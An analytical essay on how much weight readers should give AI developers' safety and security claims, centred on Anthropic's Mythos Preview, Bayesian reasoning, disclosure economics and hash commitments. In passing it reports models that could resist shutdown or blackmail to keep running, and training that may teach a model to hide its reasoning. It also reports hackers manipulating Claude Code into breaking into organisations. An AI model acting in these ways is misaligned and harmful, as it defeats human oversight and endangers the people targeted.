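# Corporate credibility and the burden of proof for AI developers' safety and security claims

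## What AI developers claim about safety and security, and why outsiders cannot easily check

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI developers publicly report what a new model can do, how it behaved in tests, what prevents people from misusing it, and which attacks they have detected or suffered. Customers, investors and regulators act on these reports. The companies profit when readers believe the reports, and only the companies hold the evidence for many of their claims.

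In law, the burden of proof combines the duty to supply evidence for a claim with the risk of losing if the evidence falls short. That risk matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot, and tests don't settle whether it leaks patient records. If the developer carries the burden, the hospital does not buy the chatbot, whereas if the hospital carries it, the chatbot goes into service until somebody demonstrates a leak. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a claim is accepted for a given purpose, and a hospital can reasonably set it higher than a hobbyist would.

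*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave an early explanation of why proof is hard to obtain in AI. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published principles of conduct, but outsiders had little way of telling whether they followed them. The paper proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. Among its sample claims, an inspector could look for evidence that a developer follows a stated protocol for handling data, but would have almost nothing to check in a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests". The paper drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, standards and institutions and very little on the manufacturer's publicity.

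Interested parties also helped write the report. Miles Brundage and several co-authors worked at OpenAI, which might face outside checks. Another co-author, Heidy Khlaaf, worked at Adelard, a private company that might be paid to make such checks. The report names Adelard as an example of the bodies that could carry out technical oversight. These interests are no reason to reject the report's argument.

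### Four kinds of claim

Capability claims describe what a model can do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's maintainers), including some "in every major operating system and every major web browser". If people believe such a claim, the developer gains customers and investors will pay more for a stake in it. Security companies that joined the project also benefit, because they can tell clients they have the model. Rivals may lose sales to the developer, but they gain if the public concludes that AI in general has become this powerful. Anthropic also wrote that these capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead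 in AI, a policy that suits an American developer.

Other claims concern behaviour: whether a model follows instructions, deceives its users or oversteps the limits they set. Developers usually make these claims in a system card (sometimes called a model card), a report describing a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A reassuring system card encourages customers to give the model more authority and gives regulators a reason to hold back. But developers also publish unflattering claims about behaviour. When Anthropic filed in the autumn of 2026 for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, it told investors that AI models could "resist shutdown" and resort to blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This candour also benefits the company, because shareholders who have read the warning will find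 it harder to complain later. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks.

A third group of claims concerns safeguards against misuse and the security of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic described strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes that it had designed to block misuse. If regulators and customers believe this, regulators are more likely to tolerate a release, customers are more willing to share their data, and a rival with looser controls starts to look reckless. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*,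 Anthropic also conceded in the filing that people might circumvent its classifiers and monitoring, or that staff might disable them by accident. The two statements are compatible because "designed to block misuse" describes an intention, which no successful misuse would refute.

Finally, developers make claims about attacks and incidents. NDTV Profit also reports one that Anthropic cited to investors. In September 2025 the company said it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations around the world, and that a few of the attempts had succeeded. A reader who accepts the account will probably think better of Anthropic's monitoring. Officials who want stricter policy towards China can cite it as an example, and security companies can use the threat to sell their products. The account also counts against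 Anthropic, because the attackers used its own tool.

### When danger sells

AI developers do not always have an incentive to play down the dangers of their products, because warning that a model could do great harm also advertises its power. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from the web. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI declined to release the full model for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive language at scale. It instead released a version 8% of the size, as MIT Technology Review reported, and then larger versions in stages. Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

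That ending does not show that the warning was unfounded. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The staged release may have prevented some harm, or there may have been little to prevent. OpenAI had also been more tentative than its reputation suggests. In its announcement, which ended with an invitation to apply for jobs there, it called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

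Mythos Preview followed a similar course. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale but gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits and set prices for use after that. Less than two months later it submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents, and within the year it had released a public model of the same generation with added safeguards. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sums up the pattern as "Scare, hype, release" and points out that several people who signed the GPT-2 announcement later joined Anthropic. Marcus has his own interest in doubting such claims, since his readers come to him for scepticism. Tom's Hardware read the Mythos claims as a sales pitch. The order of events does not show whether Anthropic's warnings were sincere, because a company that feared the model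 would also have given defenders a head start and released it more widely once it had safeguards. In April Anthropic had already named wide, safe deployment as its eventual goal.

AI developers have a lot of money at stake in their safety claims, whether those claims stress danger or play it down. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and CBS News put its expected value above $1 trillion. The company told investors that a failure to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and its results, which gives it a financial reason to protect its reputation for safety. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, describes how the company also presented the share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The blogger Zvi read the whole filing and concluded in *Anthropic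 Files Its S-1* that it plays the danger down "quite a lot" to make Anthropic look like a normal company. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but companies have legal reasons to write such lists at length, so this does not refute him. If he is right, Anthropic played down the danger when asking the public to invest, even though it stressed the danger when asking the software industry to act.

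### What the developer sees and the outsider does not

The most obvious obstacle is that outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer invites them. Anthropic published a 244-page card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026). Readers of the card could study Anthropic's tests but not repeat them. Invited partners could run their own tests, but they depended on Anthropic for access and, in many cases, for credits.

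Releasing a model publicly lets outsiders check more of a developer's claims, but not all of them. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 later in 2026, it included a restriction that degraded performance on some AI research tasks, and it did not tell users when this happened. Even a customer who used the model every day could have mistaken the weaker answers for its best. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reported that researchers objected and that Anthropic changed the restriction so that users would receive a notice.

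A developer has the full logs of its tests and knows how many attempts failed, while the public usually sees only a selection. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that it had picked its GPT-2 samples by hand and that good ones took a few tries, with about half the attempts succeeding on familiar topics. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run that found one 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, and that it was one of a thousand runs costing just under $20,000 in all. A reader given only the smaller figure would badly underestimate what finding such a flaw costs. Khlaaf, who co-wrote the 2020 report, told Mashable that the Mythos announcement had left out the rate of false alarms, a comparison with existing tools and the amount of human review.

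Security practices are even harder to see. Anthropic warned investors about hackers working for foreign states and about people who might take a job under a false identity to steal its secrets. Outsiders have almost no way to judge how well the company guards against either. Claims about unpatched flaws are hard to check for a different reason, which is that publishing the evidence would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that over 99% of the flaws they had found still had no patch, and they conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

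Some of this secrecy is legitimate. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have good reason to protect commercial secrets, personal information and systems that people could misuse, but object when developers use those reasons to evade scrutiny. By that standard, developers have a very strong case for withholding an unpatched flaw, but only for a limited time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws reported before January 2027. After that, the default falls to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or to the release of a patch if that comes sooner, with full technical details normally following 30 days after the patch. Model weights and the details of a company's defences deserve protection for as long as they are in use. Some test logs also need protection because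 they contain working attacks or users' data. Developers seem to have much less reason to withhold the number of failed runs or the share of false alarms, since neither figure helps an attacker.

Developers who have reason to keep material from the public may still be able to show it to some outsiders. Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditors could examine it under secure conditions. Even with full access, some people would be unable to check developers' claims. In its summary of the 2020 report, OpenAI included the question of how an academic could study large AI systems without industry's computing resources.

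### Terms used in vulnerability reports

Much of the public evidence about Mythos Preview consists of counts, and the terms used for what is counted have narrow meanings. A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives the example of CVE-2026-5194, a since-patched flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Anyone can use the record to look up the flaw without relying on the finder's account, but the record does not establish how much of the work a model did.

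A severity rating grades the impact of a flaw as critical, high, medium or low, and it can depend on who assigns it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a single finding can have separate ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainer, though the last two exist only if the firm or maintainer has assessed the finding. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. In April, when the company spoke of thousands of serious flaws, people had reviewed 198 of the reports.

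Anthropic uses "true positive rate" to mean the share of reviewed findings that reviewers judged to be real flaws. Help Net Security reported an early figure of more than 90%, from 1,752 findings that Anthropic and six outside firms had assessed. The calculation includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer has decided not to fix, so a rate of 90% on 100 reviewed findings could mean far fewer than 90 new flaws. Statisticians normally use the same term for the share of all existing flaws that a search catches. Nobody can calculate that share for an operating system or a browser, because nobody knows how many flaws are still in it.

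## How far a claim from an interested party should change a reader's mind

A company can profit from a true claim, so a commercial interest does not show that a claim is false. The interest matters because it makes the company more willing to make the claim even if it is false. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief based on new evidence, shows how much difference this should make.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Even odds (1 to 1) mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%. The reader takes the odds from before the claim and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

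odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

The evidence here is that the developer made the claim. Suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses nearly all requests for help with hacking, and a customer had thought this as likely to be true as false. The customer estimates that the developer would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The announcement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true (the likelihood ratio), so the odds move from even to 3 to 2, and the customer should now be 60% sure. If the probability of a false announcement were only 0.1, the ratio would be 9, and the customer should be 90% sure.

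| Chance that a developer would make the claim if it were false | Likelihood ratio (0.9 if true) | Belief after the claim, starting from 50% | Belief after the claim, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 50% |

The announcement in the top row should not change the customer's mind, because the developer would have made it whether or not it was true. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral. The chance of a false claim includes errors caused by poor tests or by staff reporting only the best runs, as well as lies, so the customer can use the formula without deciding whether anybody was dishonest.

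Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and a reader can reach almost any answer by choosing convenient ones. The formula still helps readers avoid two common mistakes. The first is forgetting the starting odds. A reader who gave a surprising claim a 10% chance should be only 50% sure of it even after a very credible announcement. The second is counting the same evidence twice. If a security company runs its own tests on a model and agrees with the developer, the reader can multiply by a second likelihood ratio, and two ratios of 1.5 raise a belief from 50% to 69%. If the security company merely repeats the developer's figures, the second ratio is close to 1, and newspapers quoting the company don't raise it.

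### What makes a false claim less likely

Penalties help, but only in combination with a real chance of exposure. Suppose a false claim would bring a company $10 million in sales and cost it $50 million in fines and lost customers if somebody exposed it. The claim still pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 10%, and no penalty will deter a company that is sure nobody can find out. (A damaged reputation can serve as the penalty as well as a fine can.)

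The wording and timing of a company's claim affect how much it should change a reader's mind, because they affect whether the company risks being proved wrong. In April 2026, outsiders could not check most of what Anthropic said about the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but the company had committed to publishing details later. If it expected to keep that commitment, it had a reason to be careful in April. Its statement to investors that it had "designed" its guardrails to block misuse carries no such risk, because it describes only an intention.

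Readers can also give more weight to statements against the speaker's interest, because companies seldom invent bad news about themselves. Anthropic has admitted that it accidentally trained against a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Such training may teach a model to omit revealing parts of its reasoning. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the mistake, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to make it up.

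Most unflattering statements about AI are harder to classify. Anthropic's report that hackers had used Claude Code to break into a few organisations embarrassed the company, but also showed that the tool was powerful. Its warning to investors that models could resist shutdown also protects it from their complaints, so it would probably have printed the warning whether the danger was large or small. If the probability of printing it were 0.95 when the danger was large and 0.8 when it was small, the warning would raise a reader's belief in a large danger from 50% to only 54%. So the reader has to consider who will hear the statement and what the company wants from each audience.

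An admission is evidence only for the thing admitted. When OpenAI admitted that it had picked its GPT-2 samples by hand, it gave readers good reason to believe its estimate of how many attempts failed, but no new reason to believe that the full model was dangerous.

### Why silence can be bad news

Developers choose what to leave out, and economists have a precise argument for treating omissions as unfavourable. Milgrom imagined a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. Grossman (1981) studied the same problem in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Both concluded that sellers end up revealing what they know.

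Suppose five companies each own a model and privately hold a reliable safety grade for it. The grades run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), no two models have the same grade, and customers pay for a model according to the grade they expect it to have.

1. If every company keeps quiet, customers expect the average grade, which is 3. The owners of the 4 and the 5 can do better than that by publishing, so they publish.
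2. Customers now know that the silent companies hold the 1, the 2 and the 3. They expect a 2, and the owner of the 3 publishes.
3. Only the 1 and the 2 are left, with an average of 1.5, so the owner of the 2 publishes as well.
4. The company with the worst model is the only one still silent, and its silence tells customers the grade.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom describes the customer's resulting attitude as "extreme skepticism", and it applies to vague statements as well as to silence. In his analysis, a salesman may report a range instead of a figure, as long as the range includes the true value, and the customer assumes the worst value in the range. By this reasoning, a customer who reads that a model blocked "most" attacks should assume it blocked only 51%, because a company that had measured 95% would have published that figure.

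The result depends on conditions that AI developers often do not meet. Milgrom assumed that a company loses nothing by reporting and that the customer can tell when something is missing. Suppose instead that publishing a grade hurts a company as much as losing one and a half grades, perhaps because the details help rivals. The company with a 3 would end up with 1.5 by publishing and with 2 by joining the silent companies, so it doesn't publish. Customers should then read silence as a 2 on average, which is still a bad sign but no longer implies the lowest grade.

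Silence is also harder to interpret when the company may not have the evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test occasionally produces no clear result. The seller announces results that show high quality and stays quiet about those that show low quality, so the buyer can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Suppose half of all models are safe and developers announce only good results. If 80% of developers have a conclusive test, a silent developer's model has a 17% chance of being safe. If only 20% have one, the chance is 44%, close to the initial 50%.

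When a developer leaves a number out of a claim, a reader should ask whether the developer is likely to have it and how easily it could publish it. Khlaaf, for example, complained that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview left out the rate of false alarms. The rate would have been easy to publish, which makes the omission look bad. But in April people had reviewed only 198 reports, so Anthropic had a limited basis for any figure, and a later, larger review found a favourable rate. If that review was sound, a reader who had assumed the worst would have been mistaken.

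### Talk that nobody can check

Milgrom's salesman can withhold information but cannot lie. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel removed that restriction in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), where the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk. The speaker can still convey some information, but how much depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge.

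Suppose a model's true capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The customer wants to know the true figure, and the developer wants the customer to believe a figure 0.1 higher. Exact reports fail because the developer would add 0.1 if the customer believed them, and 0.2 if the customer learned to subtract 0.1. The developer can still communicate credibly with two vague messages, calling the model "modest" if its capability is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above. Knowing this, the customer takes "modest" to mean 0.15 on average and "strong" to mean 0.65. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants the customer to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers with weaker models prefer "modest" and those with stronger models prefer "strong", so the customer can rely on both words.

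Once the developer wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the customer learns nothing from its claims. This applies to a company that always wants customers to think as well of its product as possible. It would praise a bad model exactly as it praises a good one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Statements such as "we take safety very seriously" have a ratio close to 1, because they take no effort to make, nobody can easily check them, and a careless developer would make them too.

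A developer that published every result truthfully could still bias the evidence through its choice of tests. Hedlund describes a newer kind of model, introduced by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011, in which the speaker starts out knowing no more than the listener, chooses what information to generate and commits to revealing all of it. Suppose 30% of AI models are safe enough for a hospital, and the hospital buys a model when it is at least 50% sure the model is safe. The developer designs a test that every safe model passes, along with three in seven of the unsafe ones. Of 100 models, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass. A pass therefore leaves the hospital exactly 50% sure, and it buys all 60. With a test that only safe models passed, it would have bought 30. To detect the problem, the hospital would need to know how often an unsafe model passes.

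### How people actually read interested sources

This theory assumes that readers think about the speaker's motives. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people do so in a laboratory game. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver earned more for a more accurate one. Senders could not lie, so unravelling should have led them to show every number above 1.

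In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. Senders had predicted the guesses correctly on average, which means they withheld numbers because it worked. Guessers were too trusting when players did not receive repeated feedback about their mistakes. Readers of AI announcements are usually in the same position, since they may never learn what a developer left out. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

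Doctors who read company-funded research sometimes err in the other direction. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent specialists in internal medicine short summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The summaries described trials of high, medium or low rigour, and either named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or listed no funder. That made 27 versions, and 269 physicians responded, according to Darrow (2012), in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*

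The physicians recognised good methods, but they also marked down company-funded trials. When a summary named a company as funder, the odds of a better rating were 0.63 times those for a summary that listed no funder for rigour, 0.71 times for confidence in the results and 0.68 times for willingness to prescribe the drug. The prescribing figure would turn a 50% chance into about 40%. The odds of being willing to prescribe were almost half lower with company funding than with NIH funding. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress, in *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012), that the physicians had marked down strong and weak trials to a similar degree. He accepted there was good reason for extra vigilance, but worried that sound research might not reach patients because of who had funded it.

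*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study, defends the physicians. Companies make many decisions in a trial that a summary cannot show. They may compare the drug with a weak rival, replace the planned measure of success with one that came out better, or never publish the failures, and the trial can still look large, randomised and blinded. On this view the physicians were right to trust the results less than the visible rigour alone would warrant, because that rigour did not cover everything that mattered. The post also notes an important limitation of the study, that the participants knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding.

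Researchers who hid their purpose from participants found a much smaller effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. The summaries mentioned the funding, both the funding and the researchers' ties to the company, or neither. The doctors rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Naming the funder changed the average by 0.2 points, and naming the ties as well lowered it by 0.4 points, but both differences could easily be chance. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect, so it may have missed a modest discount.

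Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found a similar result among 395 Dutch psychiatrists who read about an invented antipsychotic. Disclosing company funding made no clear difference to credibility, even though the psychiatrists strongly agreed, when asked afterwards, that drug companies can influence results. They seem to have known this in general without applying it to what they had just read.

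The same psychiatrists found the study more credible when its results were unfavorable to the new drug. They rated its credibility 5.10 out of 10 when the drug did no better than an existing one and had worse side effects, and 4.29 when it did better. This difference was the same whether or not a company had paid for the study. If the psychiatrists had been reasoning about interests, they would have given extra credit to a company that published evidence against its own drug, since a company has most reason to bury such a study. Readers of AI disclosures may likewise fail to give extra credit to developers that publish evidence against their own systems.

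### What drug trials can teach about AI claims

Medicine is a useful comparison because researchers have counted how often company-funded studies favour the company. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials those papers covered at more than 8,000. The review found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often.

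A reader cannot work out from the 1.27 ratio alone how much to discount a company's favourable result, because the ratio could reflect either bias or skill in choosing which drugs to test. Suppose half of all drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that do not. Half of all results are then favourable, and a favourable result should make the reader 80% sure that the drug works. Companies, at 1.27 times the rate, would report favourable results about 64% of the time. If all the extra favourable results concerned drugs that do not work, the reader should be only 63% sure. If companies had instead been better at picking promising drugs to test, the reader should be about 91% sure. Cochrane's reviewers favour bias as the explanation, and they rate the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality.

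The size of the effect also varies by field. Katan's *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (2007) reported that in research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, the odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid. If half of the studies without that funding were favourable, 80% to 89% of the studies with it would be, compared with 64% at Cochrane's ratio. Among studies that tested a drink on people, none of the 16 funded solely by the manufacturer had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of 19 others. Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for AI, so a reader who applies a number from medicine to AI is guessing.

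Some lessons from company-sponsored clinical trials apply to AI developers' claims. Cochrane found that company trials were no worse on the usual checks of method, and were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). A developer's tests may likewise look careful and still favour the developer. Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies, which is a good reason to read the figures in a system card before the announcement that summarises them. A favourable result is also weaker evidence when nearly all published results are favourable. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of the trials with only company funding favoured the sponsor, as did 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so these percentages would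 be lower for trials in general.

AI differs from medicine in ways that make the discount harder to estimate. Cochrane could compare company studies with independent ones, but for an unreleased model there may be no independent study. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective, whereas an AI developer can gain from making its model look either safe or dangerous, so the reader may not know which way to correct. The medical evidence is also weakest on harm, the question closest to AI safety. Cochrane had only four papers on it, and its estimate was so imprecise that company studies might have reported favourable results much less often than other studies or nearly three times as often.

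### Reading model releases as advertising

Some critics would treat everything in a model release as advertising instead of estimating how much weight each claim deserves. A developer spends a lot of money on a new model and needs customers and investors to recover it, so it has little reason to assess the model evenhandedly. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recommends that readers "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until they can verify them independently. In Bayesian terms, he gives those claims a likelihood ratio close to 1.

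Newport supports this with the case of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found over 500 serious flaws, so the ability to find them was not new. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security test, up from 66.6%. He considers this solid but incremental progress, although the failure rate fell by about half. He adds that outside researchers had found some of the same flaws with small, cheap models.

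This argument has problems, and some come from the rule itself. The 500 flaws and both test scores are Anthropic's own figures, so a reader who almost entirely discounted the company's claims could not use them. Newport is probably right to use them, because they make the announcement look less impressive and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent them. But deciding that requires judging a particular statement, which a blanket rule is supposed to make unnecessary.

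He also treats two reports about the cheap models as separate findings, one from the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one from the researcher Stanislav Fort. A reader pointed out in the comments that both described the same experiment by the security company Aisle, so they count as one finding. Aisle had given the models the faulty section of code directly, often with hints, and acknowledged that their performance was therefore an upper limit on what they could do unaided. Aisle has its own flaw-finding system and gains if people believe that the choice of model matters less than the system around it, so claims against a developer need weighing too.

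A reader can treat a release as advertising and still learn from it. Milgrom's salesman cares only about his commission, but the customer still learns everything from him because he cannot misreport and the customer knows when he is withholding something. A checkable figure in an advertisement can likewise be good evidence. The critics' rule works well for uncheckable praise, where the likelihood ratio is close to 1, but badly for specific claims that would seriously harm the developer if they proved false.

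Waiting for independent verification does the most harm when the claim is a true warning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious danger is real. A developer then reports the danger in a form that would be hard to fake, and such a report is nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The reader should now be 50% sure, which for some dangers is enough to justify precautions. A reader who waits for verification stays at 10%. In April 2026, nearly all the flaws that Anthropic reported were still secret, so anyone who waited for public proof would not have had it during the months when the warning was most useful.

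## How a disclosure can be made open to disproof

A developer can shorten the wait for verification by wording its claim so that outsiders can test it. "Our model blocks nearly all attempts at misuse" is too loose for that. If a journalist gets the model to write a fraudulent email, the company can reply that this was one of the rare exceptions, that the request wasn't really misuse, or that the journalist used an old version. Suppose the company publishes this instead:

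> On 1 March 2027 we sent all 400 requests in the public Test Set A to Model 2.1, five times each, with the safeguards our customers get. The model refused 1,940 of the 2,000 requests. Model 2.0 refused 1,720 in the same test. We will publish every answer by 1 June, and anyone with a standard account can repeat the test.

| What the new claim contains | In this example | What the company could do without it |
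|---|---|---|
| A defined population | The 400 requests in Test Set A | Decide afterwards which requests count as misuse |
| A full denominator | 2,000 attempts, including the 60 failures | Report only the runs that went well |
| A named model version | Model 2.1 with customer safeguards | Blame any failure on a different version |
| A comparison | 86% for Model 2.0, against 97% | Present an ordinary score as a breakthrough |
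| A date by which it can fail | 1 June | Say indefinitely that the evidence is coming |
| Material others can rerun | Public requests, published answers, open accounts | Ask readers to trust its count |

The new claim is also much narrower. A model could refuse 97% of these requests and still help with dangerous ones that aren't in the test, and the company could raise the score by training the model on the public requests. So a falsifiable claim can be true and still lack the information a hospital or regulator needs.

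Claims in Anthropic's technical post on Mythos Preview meet these tests to very different degrees. Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached level 3 once and never went higher. A reader therefore knows what was tested, roughly how many times, and how the named models compared. But an outsider could repeat the test only with access to the model and the exact list of entry points.

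Their Firefox result is harder to interpret without an exact number of attempts. Opus 4.6 had turned a set of known flaws in the browser into working attacks twice in "several hundred attempts", and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the company repeated the experiment. If that took 250 attempts, the model succeeded 72% of the time, and if it took 900, only 20%. Either rate would be a huge improvement on Opus 4.6, but the higher one would make repairs more urgent. The attacks also worked on a stand-in for part of Firefox that lacked the browser's sandbox and other defences, so the result does not cover the browser people use.

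A single exception would disprove Anthropic's claim to have found flaws in every major operating system and browser, but only Anthropic knew which systems it had searched without success. A claim can therefore be falsifiable in principle even when no outsider is able to disprove it.

Tests built by outsiders help with some of this. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview performed best on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks for writing attacks. Anthropic did not choose the tasks, though it did decide to report the results.

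### How a hash commitment works

Developers sometimes have evidence they cannot safely publish yet, such as a working attack on unpatched software. A hash commitment lets them commit to the evidence now and reveal it later. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

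1. The developer writes a document describing the flaw.
2. It runs the document through a hash function. SHA-3-224, the function Anthropic used in April, gives a code of 56 characters.
3. It publishes the code and keeps the document secret.
4. When the flaw has a patch, it publishes the document.
5. Anyone can run the document through the same function and compare the result with the published code. If they match, the document is the one the developer committed to.

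The commitment is binding if the developer cannot swap the document for another. To cheat, it would have to prepare two documents with the same code, which would take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts with SHA-3-224. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need more than 100 million years.

A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the document's contents from the code. Hash functions are very hard to run backwards, but an outsider can guess the document and check the guess by hashing it. Suppose a developer commits to the sentence "Model 2.1 refused N of 2,000 requests", with the true number in place of N. There are only 2,001 possible sentences, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. The developer can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the sentence before hashing it, because a guesser would then have to get those characters right too.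 The developer publishes the string with the sentence later.

A matching hash shows that a document existed by the time its code was published, but not that its claims are true. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files behind their codes "could be empty". Anybody can rule that out, because the SHA-3-224 code of an empty file begins with 6b4e0342 and none of the codes in the post does, but a page of nonsense would pass the same check. Even when a revealed document describes a flaw in detail, somebody still has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it. If the document rates the flaw as critical, the hash proves only that the developer gave it that rating before publishing the code.

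A hash also doesn't show that a list is complete. Someone could publish the hashes of two opposite predictions before an election and reveal only the correct one. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes whose contents are never revealed, provided that the developer can't delete any without anyone noticing.

Finally, a hash does not show when it was computed. A company can compute one in August and label it "June". Outsiders can establish only that the document existed by the time the hash was first made public, and to do that they need a copy of the hash kept by someone other than the company, such as a message on a mailing list or a page in a web archive.

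### The hashes of April 2026

The April post included 15 hashes. Their subjects included two attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen, flaws in cryptography libraries and several ways of taking over a computer. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to its document within "90 plus 45 days" of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Announcing Project Glasswing the same day, Anthropic promised only to reveal the specifics "after a fix is in place", which doesn't commit it to revealing a flaw that is never fixed.

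In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately, waits for a fixed period, and then goes public whether or not there is a patch. The wait gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw, and the deadline puts pressure on it to do so. Researchers typically allow 90 days, according to Tech Brew. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first, but also to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Garrity called these statements contradictory in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities and competes for attention with such announcements. The statements are compatible if the first covers the basic facts and the second covers instructions that an attacker could follow. If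 a maintainer patched a flaw on day 90, Anthropic would then publish the full details on day 135.

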